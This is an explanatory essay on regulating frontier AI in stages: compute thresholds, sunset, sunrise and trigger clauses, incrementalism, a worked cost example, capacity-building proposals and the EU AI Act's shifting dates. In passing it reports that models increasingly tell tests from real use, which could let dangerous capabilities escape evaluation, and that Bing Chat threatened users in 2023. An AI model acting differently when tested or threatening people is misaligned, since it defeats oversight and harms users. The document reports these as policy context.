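# Staged, experimental and sunset-based regulation of frontier AI

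## What it means to regulate frontier AI in steps

Staged regulation introduces the rules for a technology step by step, and each step can be revised in light of the one before. The alternative is comprehensive up-front regulation, in which one broad law sets most duties before anyone understands the technology's harms well. Governments now face this choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known broad law. California's SB 53 of 2025 is closer to a first step, since it mainly requires large developers to publish and report information.

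### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model learns patterns from huge amounts of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing software or answering chemistry questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make these models. During pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and much more human labour.

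American policy documents often call these systems foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, reserves the word "frontier" for the most capable of them. The word is relative, so the models it covers change as developers release better ones. But a law needs a fixed threshold, and lawmakers have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need about two months.

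Training compute measures an input to a model and only roughly predicts what the model can do, but governments use it as a proxy for capability and risk. The practical reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that only a few companies can attempt a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone else. However, the proxy has been getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, known as inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it compared attaches duties to training compute and none to inference.

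Few firms build frontier models because few can afford to. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Developers also have to pay for chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026.

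### The timing problem

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, drivers and manufacturers had strong reasons to resist changes.

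This problem arises more abruptly with frontier AI than it did with cars when developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may lead to useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

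*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the Collingridge dilemma is real but far from paralysing. Regulators coped well where a new technology did harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants. They also coped with civil aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to predict but competent organisations run a limited number of highly controlled facilities. They did worse with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities and with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. Frontier AI seems to share features with more than one of these groups. The small number of developers makes control easier, as in aviation, but open release removes much of that advantage, and a general-purpose model is close to the definition of a diffuse capability.

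A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a gap in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes two results: obsolete rules for some problems and no real oversight for others. The compute threshold is an example. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. California enacted its law that September, quickly by legislative standards, and called for a first official review of its definitions by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's trend line has about 30 models over the threshold by then, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and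 148 by the end of 2028 if the threshold stays the same.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the law should not try to keep up with new technology, because legislators who write rules for a specific technology are codifying guesses, and courts can handle most problems with the general law of injury, contract and fraud. This is a serious argument for ordinary harms, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk (roughly, a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage), which frontier AI laws mainly address. The threat of liability can deter such harm, but much of the courts' work begins after somebody has been harmed, and the damages may exceed what any company can pay.

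### One audit rule in several legal forms

Suppose a legislature wants independent annual audits of each frontier developer's precautions against catastrophic risk. The audit is the same in every row below, and only the rule's legal form changes.

| Form | How the audit duty would read | If lawmakers then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent at once | Every frontier developer has a yearly audit, starting now. | Audits continue indefinitely. |
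| Phase-in: a duty widens on dates fixed in the law | The two largest developers start next year; the rest follow in year three. | The duty grows to full size on schedule. |
| Sunset clause: a law or power ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | Audits start now, and the duty ends after five years. | Audits stop being compulsory, even if they were working. |
| Sunrise clause: a law takes effect only when stated conditions hold | Audits start once the regulator has hired 30 technical staff. | Audits start if the regulator can hire, and never start if it cannot. |
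| Regulatory sandbox: a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's guidance, sometimes with rules relaxed | Three volunteers try the audit on a new model for 18 months, while the regulator waives some other paperwork. | The trial ends, the waiver lapses, and no developer has to have an audit. |
| Trigger rule, or if-then commitment: a duty fixed in advance applies only once a stated event or capability occurs | A developer needs audits once its model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. | Nothing happens until a model crosses the line; then the duty applies without a new vote. |

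The last column matters most because legislatures do nothing most of the time. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, observe that agreement on a rule is hard to win and that governing institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. Dickinson describes the same tendency inside agencies, called ossification, in which procedural demands and legal risk accumulate until officials would rather leave an old rule alone than rewrite it. The two audit bills impose the same duty when they pass, but their outcomes differ if the legislature is evenly split five years later. The permanent version stays in force because its opponents lack a majority to repeal it, while the sunset version expires because its supporters lack a majority to renew it.

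A phase-in may not be cautious if the law fixes every date in advance. The audit then reaches full size whether or not anyone learned anything from the early rounds, and legislators who want to stop at two developers have to pass a new law. A phase-in is staged regulation in the full sense only when someone has a real chance to revise the next step. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something of this kind for incident reporting: start with a tightly defined set of harms, review the reports, and consider letting agencies widen the criteria.

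Sunrise clauses and trigger rules both delay a duty, the first until the state is ready and the second until the technology becomes dangerous. If the audit law has a sunrise clause, a government that dislikes audits can block them without a vote by understaffing the regulator. A trigger rule depends on measurement, so if nobody tests the model, or the test misses the capability, the audit duty won't take effect when it should. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could cause tests to miss capabilities. Companies already have voluntary trigger rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which names capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

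A sandbox gives the regulator experience, but it does not necessarily show whether the audit made anyone safer. To find that out, lawmakers need a policy experiment, which tries a rule in a limited place or period and measures the outcomes against a comparison. With perhaps five companies at the frontier, it is hard to find audited and unaudited firms that are otherwise alike, and the catastrophes that the audit is meant to prevent are hopefully too rare to count.

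Any of these forms can also include a retrospective review, which is a scheduled check of whether a rule has done what it was meant to do. A review alone does not change what happens if lawmakers do nothing. Even if a report strongly criticizes a permanent audit requirement, the requirement stays in force until someone acts. If the requirement has a sunset date, a report delivered six months beforehand reaches lawmakers when they already have to decide whether to renew it.

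### How much, when, and how easily changed

How much to regulate AI, when to start, and how easily a rule can change are separate choices, though arguments about regulating in steps often conflate them. A legislature could forbid developers to release any frontier model that has failed its audit and let the ban expire after two years, which would be strict but temporary. It could instead adopt a light, permanent rule, such as requiring one page a year on safety practices. A trigger rule can be very strict and still require nothing of developers until its trigger is met.

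Dickinson objects that technology-specific rules outlast their usefulness, that legislators lack the knowledge to write good ones, and that big technology companies will bend them to their own benefit. A sunset clause addresses the first objection. It does little about legislators' lack of knowledge when they first write the rules, and it may make the lobbying worse, since every renewal gives the companies another chance to influence the rules.

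*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how a society learns about a dangerous technology, separates learning by waiting from learning by doing. Waiting takes time, and doing is risky because, in the model, nobody can undo the technology afterwards. A government that holds off on rules while companies keep building larger models is learning mostly by doing, so "wait and see" is a less careful policy than it sounds.

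Starting early doesn't require detailed rules either. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that policymakers begin with broad principles, closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and write more specific rules as they learn. In the audit example, the first version would require a competent independent check and leave the list of tests for later. The paper explicitly assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can tolerate the uncertainty and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them.

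Two groups tend to favour regulating in steps. One wants to protect innovation and likes rules that are narrow or expire, because a mistake then does limited damage. The other wants to begin before full agreement exists. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes that state's reasoning in this second way, as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. The two groups can support the same first step and still disagree about what should happen if no further step follows.

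## The case for small, reversible steps, and where it fails

### Muddling through and correctable decisions

The main arguments for small steps are older than the debate over AI. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, imagined an administrator setting policy on inflation. If she follows the textbook, she ranks every value at stake by importance, including full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. She then compares every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market, and picks the one that achieves the most.

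Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought that this method works only for very simple problems. In practice, an administrator starts with one main goal, perhaps stable prices, and compares a few options she remembers from earlier disputes. She has no theory that can predict precisely what each option would do, so she looks at the results of small changes in the past and expects similar changes to have similar results. She expects to get only part of what she wants and to repeat the process when conditions change.

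Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis has held up, but that the strategy Lindblom recommended in its place has almost disappeared as a coherent method. According to Bendor, pieces of that strategy thrive in many applied fields, often combined with the kind of optimisation Lindblom argued against.

Lindblom's administrator learns from the past because the next step resembles the last one. But frontier AI can change a lot even when policy changes only a little. Because of the pacing problem, officials may learn how last year's duty worked only when they are already applying it to models with different capabilities.

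In 1980, David Collingridge opened this debate with a dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to change later. He argued that when nobody can forecast what a technology will do, people should favour decisions they can easily correct, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers often reduce this to monitoring for errors. Collingridge also wanted society to keep several technical options open, to choose technologies that still work tolerably when someone makes a mistake, and to manage entrenchment, which happens when so many other things depend on a technology that changing it means changing them too. He preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure.

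Frontier AI does poorly by that standard, because a few companies build enormous models and data centres, and thousands of other businesses build products on top of those models. Collingridge's advice also applies both to a rule and to what happens under it, which people tend to conflate. Legislators with enough votes can quickly repeal a law that permits open-weight release, but they can't recall the models that developers released while it was in force.

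### Resilience, and protection against the worst case

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a much more sweeping argument against preventing harm in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and recovering from them. He argued that anticipation has to target particular dangers, and most of the dangers people imagine never arrive, so much of the effort is wasted. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help with whatever does arrive. Wildavsky added that the same technology often causes some harms and prevents others, as vaccines do, so a society that bans every risky thing also loses protections.

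He still thought anticipation was sensible where people can predict a danger well and already have a safe remedy. The difficult case for him is a danger that nobody can predict and that society might not recover from, because resilience depends on enough people and resources remaining afterwards.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had worked for Lindblom at Yale, and Wildavsky encouraged them when their own book was in difficulty. Yet *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988) is clear about when trial and error fails. An error may affect a huge area, even the whole planet. It may be irreversible, as when chemicals contaminate an aquifer that takes centuries to recover. Evidence of the error may come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There may also be too many possible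 errors to watch for, as with the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

Morone and Woodhouse expected to find a bad record and found a surprisingly good one. Pesticides are their main example of learning by trial and error. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists put netting around a tree and its bees and sprayed it in the usual way, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and orchardists quickly took the advice. Soil damage took much longer to attract a response. Some early tests were worrying, but more reassuring ones got wider publicity, and by the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic. Morone and Woodhouse conclude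 that the long delays slowed learning but did not prevent it.

However, they don't recommend trial and error alone. The regulators they studied also protected against the worst outcomes, partly by limiting the damage if prevention failed. When uncertain, these regulators sometimes assumed the worst. They tested in advance instead of waiting to learn from experience, and they set priorities among risks. The regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to using all these strategies. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and start epidemics. Safeguards and rules followed, scientists ran thousands of experiments without any known health problem, and most of the concern had gone by the end of the decade.

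The DNA case is probably the best precedent for regulating frontier AI in steps, since the experiments went ahead under containment and people could see what happened. It is also where the comparison with AI looks weakest, because a laboratory can contain bacteria, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up containment completely. Morone and Woodhouse also restricted their study to civilian technologies that might do harm by accident, whereas a large part of the worry about frontier models is that someone will deliberately use one to make a weapon.

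The good safety record should be read with caution. Morone and Woodhouse counted only the United States, which leaves out the worst civilian technological disaster they mention, the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people. They acknowledge that Americans may have been lucky, or that some of the harm may not have appeared yet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that nine successful launches of the space shuttle Challenger helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the launch that destroyed it in 1986.

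### Learning from other jurisdictions

A federal country can try several policies at once instead of one after another. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known version of this argument in 1932, when he dissented from a ruling that struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a state licence to enter the ice business. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

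That last condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. An ice law in Oklahoma mostly affects people in Oklahoma, but a company that develops a frontier model in California can sell it in every state, so a weak Californian rule also exposes people in Ohio. A strict rule can spread too, if a developer finds it easier to follow California's rule everywhere. Everyone then gets the benefit, but researchers lose the unaffected states they would need for comparison.

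Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, raised a different objection in 1980: a state may have little reason to run the experiment at all. Politicians who try a new policy may lose their seats if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can watch and copy whatever works. Suppose a trial costs one state $6 million and produces knowledge worth $5 million to each of ten states. The trial is worth $50 million to the country, but the state that runs it would spend $6 million to gain $5 million, so all ten wait for another state to do it.

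Steven Callander and Bård Harstad modelled this problem mathematically in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015) and found that it also affects which policies get tried. In their model, districts want different things, and each chooses both whether to experiment and which policy to try. If the districts cooperated, they would try fairly similar policies so that everyone could use the results. When they act alone, each picks a policy that suits its neighbours badly, because a neighbour that can't comfortably copy it has to run its own experiment. The resulting variety makes the lessons hard to transfer.

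Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let districts experiment first and have the central government impose one common policy afterwards. Districts then compete to have their own policy adopted nationally, which gives them more reason to experiment and to choose policies that others could accept. The central government has to wait for the results, because imposing a common policy too early would prevent the experiments. It then has to impose one, since otherwise the districts have nothing to compete for.

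The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin studied a European Union arrangement, which they call experimentalist governance, that tries to organise the learning more deliberately. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status" for rivers and lakes, and on ways of measuring progress. Local bodies choose their own methods, and in return they must report what they did and let their peers question the results. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and methods. Sometimes the central body can threaten to impose a default rule so unattractive that the parties prefer to cooperate.

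The duty to report addresses part of the free-rider problem, since nobody can keep the results to themselves, but it doesn't reward anyone for taking the risk. The arrangement also needs outcomes that people can observe within a cycle or two, such as the quality of river water, which officials can test every year. Annual counts of catastrophes wouldn't work for frontier AI, so an experimentalist regime would have to rely on near misses, test results and incident reports, and somebody would have to show that these track the danger.

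### A two-period example

These arguments conflict, and an example with invented numbers helps show what they depend on. Suppose a government faces a possible danger over two periods. The danger is real with probability 0.2, and everyone learns whether it is real at the end of period one. If it is real, each period without a strict rule causes losses of 40. The rule costs 10 per period and prevents all of these losses while it is in force.

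A permanent rule costs 10 per period, or 20 in total. With no rule, the expected cost is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A government that adopts the rule now and reviews it after period one pays 10 at once and another 10 only if the danger turns out to be real, for an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. A government that waits, and regulates in period two only if the danger turns out to be real, accepts an expected harm of 0.2 × 40 = 8 in period one and an expected regulatory cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in period two, for a total of 10.

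So waiting is the best of the four options, and the permanent rule is the worst. But suppose the harm in period one were 100 instead of 40, with everything else the same.

| Policy | Expected cost if early harm is 40 | Expected cost if early harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 20 | 20 |
| No rule | 16 | 28 |
| Rule now, reviewed after period one | 12 | 12 |
| Wait, then regulate if the danger is real | 10 | 22 |

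Waiting now costs nearly twice as much as the reviewed rule. The two cost the same when early harm is 50, so waiting becomes the worse choice at a level of harm well below what most people would call a catastrophe. The reviewed rule also costs less than waiting if early harm is only 40 but the probability that the danger is real rises from 0.2 to above 0.25. People who broadly agree about the technology could easily differ by that much in their estimates of the probability.

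Irreversibility matters for the same reason. Suppose developers release a dangerous open-weight model in period one, and it does 40 of harm then and another 40 in period two whatever legislators decide. The total harm is then 80, which is past the point where waiting stops being the best choice.

The expected cost is 20 for the permanent rule and 12 for the reviewed one. The difference of 8 is the reviewed rule's option value, meaning what the government gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more. It gains the full 8 only if it repeals the rule whenever the rule turns out to be unnecessary. If the review fails to repeal an unneeded rule with probability *s*, the expected cost rises to 12 + 8*s*, because the danger is unreal with probability 0.8 and each failure wastes 10. When *s* is 0.5, the cost is 16, the same as never regulating in the milder case. When *s* is 1, the cost is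 20, the same as for the permanent rule. The record of old laws that outlive their purpose is a reason to take high values of *s* seriously.

Inertia also makes waiting worse, though critics of sticky rules mention this less often. If the legislature fails to act with probability *w* once the danger proves real, the expected loss from waiting is 10 + 6*w* in the milder case and 22 + 6*w* in the severe one. In the severe case, a permanent rule has an expected loss of 20, so it is better than waiting even if the legislature always responds (*w* = 0).

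Finally, suppose that nobody learns anything in period one. The government that started with a rule does best to drop it in period two, since the expected harm of 8 is less than the 10 from keeping it. Its total is then 18, compared with 16 if it had never adopted the rule. Small steps are therefore worthwhile when people learn something between them and revise the rule in response, and when the harm that can happen in the meantime is bounded.

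### Waiting for evidence

The example assumes that everyone learns the truth after period one, with or without a rule. That assumption is one of the main points in dispute in the actual debate.

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues that people learn mostly by trying things. He is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies. He opposes the precautionary principle, which in the form he attacks lets officials hold back an innovation until its creators prove it harmless. He thinks this disrupts the process by which companies find their mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs. He borrows Wildavsky's point that someone who must know how everything will turn out before acting can never act. Rules written in advance also miss harms that nobody foresaw, so Thierer prefers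 remedies that apply afterwards, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

Casper and colleagues think that, without rules, much of the important evidence never comes out. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues say that the company had little reason to publish one, and that companies also have a reason not to write such things down. Lawyers commonly advise employees not to record dangers in emails that an opposing lawyer could later read out in court.

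Casper and colleagues are responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed a California bill in 2024, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to demanding a great deal of it before the government acts. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and nobody has data on a harm that hasn't happened yet. Companies that stand to lose from regulation also fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues point to tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries spent years insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

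The historical comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it relies on selected cases in which the danger was real. The epidemics feared from recombinant DNA never came, and people who asked for more evidence in 1975 had a reasonable point. We can't tell from the history which kind of case frontier AI is.

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting serious incidents,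 getting risk assessments from independent outsiders and protecting employees who report violations. They compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the United States fully met only one of the 15, by having a government AI institute.

In the milder case of the two-period example, where early harm is 40, the better first step depends on who is right about learning. If Thierer is right that strict rules stop people from learning and open experiment teaches them, waiting costs 10 and starting with a strict rule costs 18. If Casper and colleagues are right that an unregulated industry keeps its evidence to itself, waiting costs 16 and a strict rule with real disclosure costs 12. But they actually propose a reporting duty, which costs less than a strict rule. Suppose the duty costs 1, prevents no harm, and lets officials learn the truth by the end of period one. The total is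 then 8 + 1 + 2 = 11, compared with 16 for waiting without the duty.

This depends on the reports being informative. A company can fill in every form and still leave out what matters, and officials who lack technical staff may not notice. Casper and colleagues try to address this by having outsiders check the documents and letting courts compare one developer's precautions with another's. They also respond to the worry that paperwork leads to heavier regulation later. If it does, they say, it will be because the information persuaded people.

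A reporting duty also does nothing about harm in period one. With early harm of 100, its loss is 23, compared with 28 for waiting in ignorance and 12 for a strict rule with a review. Thierer accepts a version of this point. He would allow extreme precaution where the possible harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, as with autonomous weapons. In May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that the vast majority of AI technologies are nothing like that, which is surely true of most AI products. The disagreement over frontier models is about whether they belong in his exception and who has to prove it. Thierer thinks critics must show with proper risk analysis that the danger is more than hypothetical, but much of the data they would need is inside the companies.

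### Building capacity before writing rules

Some people think governments can avoid choosing between acting and waiting. *Radical Optionality* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), announces an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. They advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers needed to regulate well later.

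The argument starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such large national security consequences will eventually need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists to start. LawAI doesn't defend the ten-year assumption, saying that others have debated it at length. The assumption about lead times matters most here because it explains why doing nothing now also closes off choices.

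Winter and Bullock (2026) criticise both sides of the usual debate. They object to leaving everything to markets because hardly anyone would do so with the private ownership of nuclear weapons, and because an unprepared government may panic and regulate harshly and badly. They object to detailed rules written in advance because they think governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also think that rules are stickier than people expect, so a wrong first step is hard to undo and *s*, in the example's terms, is high.

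The measures they now want are fairly modest in form: reporting and transparency duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against the theft of model weights, and much more hiring. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The word "radical" refers to the spending. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost many times over.

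This last argument would probably justify nearly any programme that someone could describe as possibly helpful, so it doesn't help a government choose among them. Money also may not be the scarcest resource. Winter and Bullock say that the US and EU governments are struggling to hire AI experts, and an expert who works on one low-value measure isn't available for another. But a weaker version of the argument is quite convincing. Winter and Bullock report that the UK gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding that its American counterpart receives, and it is hard to believe that both governments have the amount right.

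Winter and Bullock's position on federalism is close to Callander and Harstad's. They would let states pass laws, and have Congress displace those laws only after it has decided how to handle a given problem. They admit that this back-and-forth between the states and Congress will be hard, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

Capacity only partly frees a government from the choice between acting and waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that to manage a risk, a society needs enough knowledge to pick a response and enough legal, political and managerial capacity to carry it out. Winter and Bullock's programme would improve both. In the two-period example, suppose that a government with no capacity can't respond even after the danger becomes obvious. In the milder case, capacity reduces the loss from waiting from 16 to 10, so it is worth building for anything less than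 6. In the severe case, capacity reduces that loss from 28 to 22, but the loss under the reviewed rule is only 12. If an agency waits, its capacity does not reduce the harm in period one.

The result changes if capacity gives early warning. Suppose government testers have probability *d* of catching a real danger before it does harm, and officials then impose the strict rule at once. Ignoring false alarms and the cost of the testers, the expected cost in the severe case becomes 22 − 18*d*, which falls below 12 when the testers catch more than about 56% of real dangers. So the strategy could beat an early strict rule even when early harm is large, but only if the tests are good and somebody has the power to act on the results immediately.

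Winter and Bullock are least comfortable when discussing the government's power to act. Critics worry that a government given new powers will find reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026), in a shorter piece for the newsletter AI Frontiers, concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse them. Winter and Bullock respond that elected officials should keep close watch, and that the measures they recommend are too mild to be easily abused. They deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, and mention a dispute in which, as they see it, the US government misused such powers to punish the AI company Anthropic over a contract negotiation. The fear of abuse is reasonable, but powers too mild to abuse may also be too mild to stop a dangerous release, in which case a warning from the testers wouldn't prevent the harm in period one.

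A reader of Bullock's piece commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Companies will say that the evidence isn't good enough yet, and officials who have promised not to regulate prematurely will find it hard to say that it's time to act. Winter and Bullock suggest trigger rules as one way around this. But legislators would have to choose the danger and the response in advance, while they still know little about either. The strategy otherwise lets them postpone this kind of decision.

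## Comprehensive laws that were postponed in the EU and Colorado

### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Union decided in advance which dangers to address and how. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as government "social scoring" of citizens, and attach a long list of duties to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Nearly all other systems would have light duties or none.

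The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which would have been hard to classify because they have no single use. National governments wrote general-purpose AI into their version of the text in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a compute threshold only in the last round of talks, in December 2023.

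In his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses this history to argue that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He says the drafters first targeted finished products, but the field moved to general-purpose models. They then added compute thresholds and duties that apply before release. The field moved again, to models that improve by using more computing power when they answer and that developers release in many small steps. The EU had to adjust for this later in a code of practice.

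Leicht also doubts that lawmakers can foresee the next change. Chip purchases show how much computing power a company will have but not how the company will use it, since the best chips suit most kinds of AI work. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to interpret, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in capability, when it is too late to write the rules calmly.

Leicht exaggerates a little in calling the model provisions last-minute, since a version of them was in the text for a year. Later events also fit his argument less well than the drafting history does. He accepts that some rules make sense whatever form the technology takes, such as reporting requirements, security protocols and outside testing. Most of the duties that negotiators added for the largest models are of this kind, and they began on schedule. The EU has instead postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were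 in the draft from the start.

### Dates, thresholds and reviews inside the Act

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. A second EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed several of those dates.

| Duties | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices; AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 | Same, but with a weaker training duty |
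| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | Same |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Same for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
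| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The middle column shows a phase-in on fixed dates, but parts of the Act can change without a new law. The main example is the threshold for systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it seems equally capable.

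The Commission can also change the number as the technology develops, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, after which it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. This reverses the default of a sunset clause, under which the power would expire unless renewed, and seems sensible for a number that is likely to go out of date.

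The code of practice covers details that would quickly become outdated in a statute. Independent experts wrote it after consulting many groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, less than a month before the duties for models began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse have the same legal duties and must show that they meet them in another way.

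Arab48 also lists those duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

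This arrangement resembles the sequence Schuett and colleagues recommend, except that in the EU, outside experts wrote the specific rules before the Commission had supervised anyone.

Article 112 also requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The first major revision came through ordinary legislation, three years before the first full evaluation is due.

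### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission published its proposal for the new law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Companies therefore spent eight months preparing for a deadline that was still legally binding but would probably be postponed.

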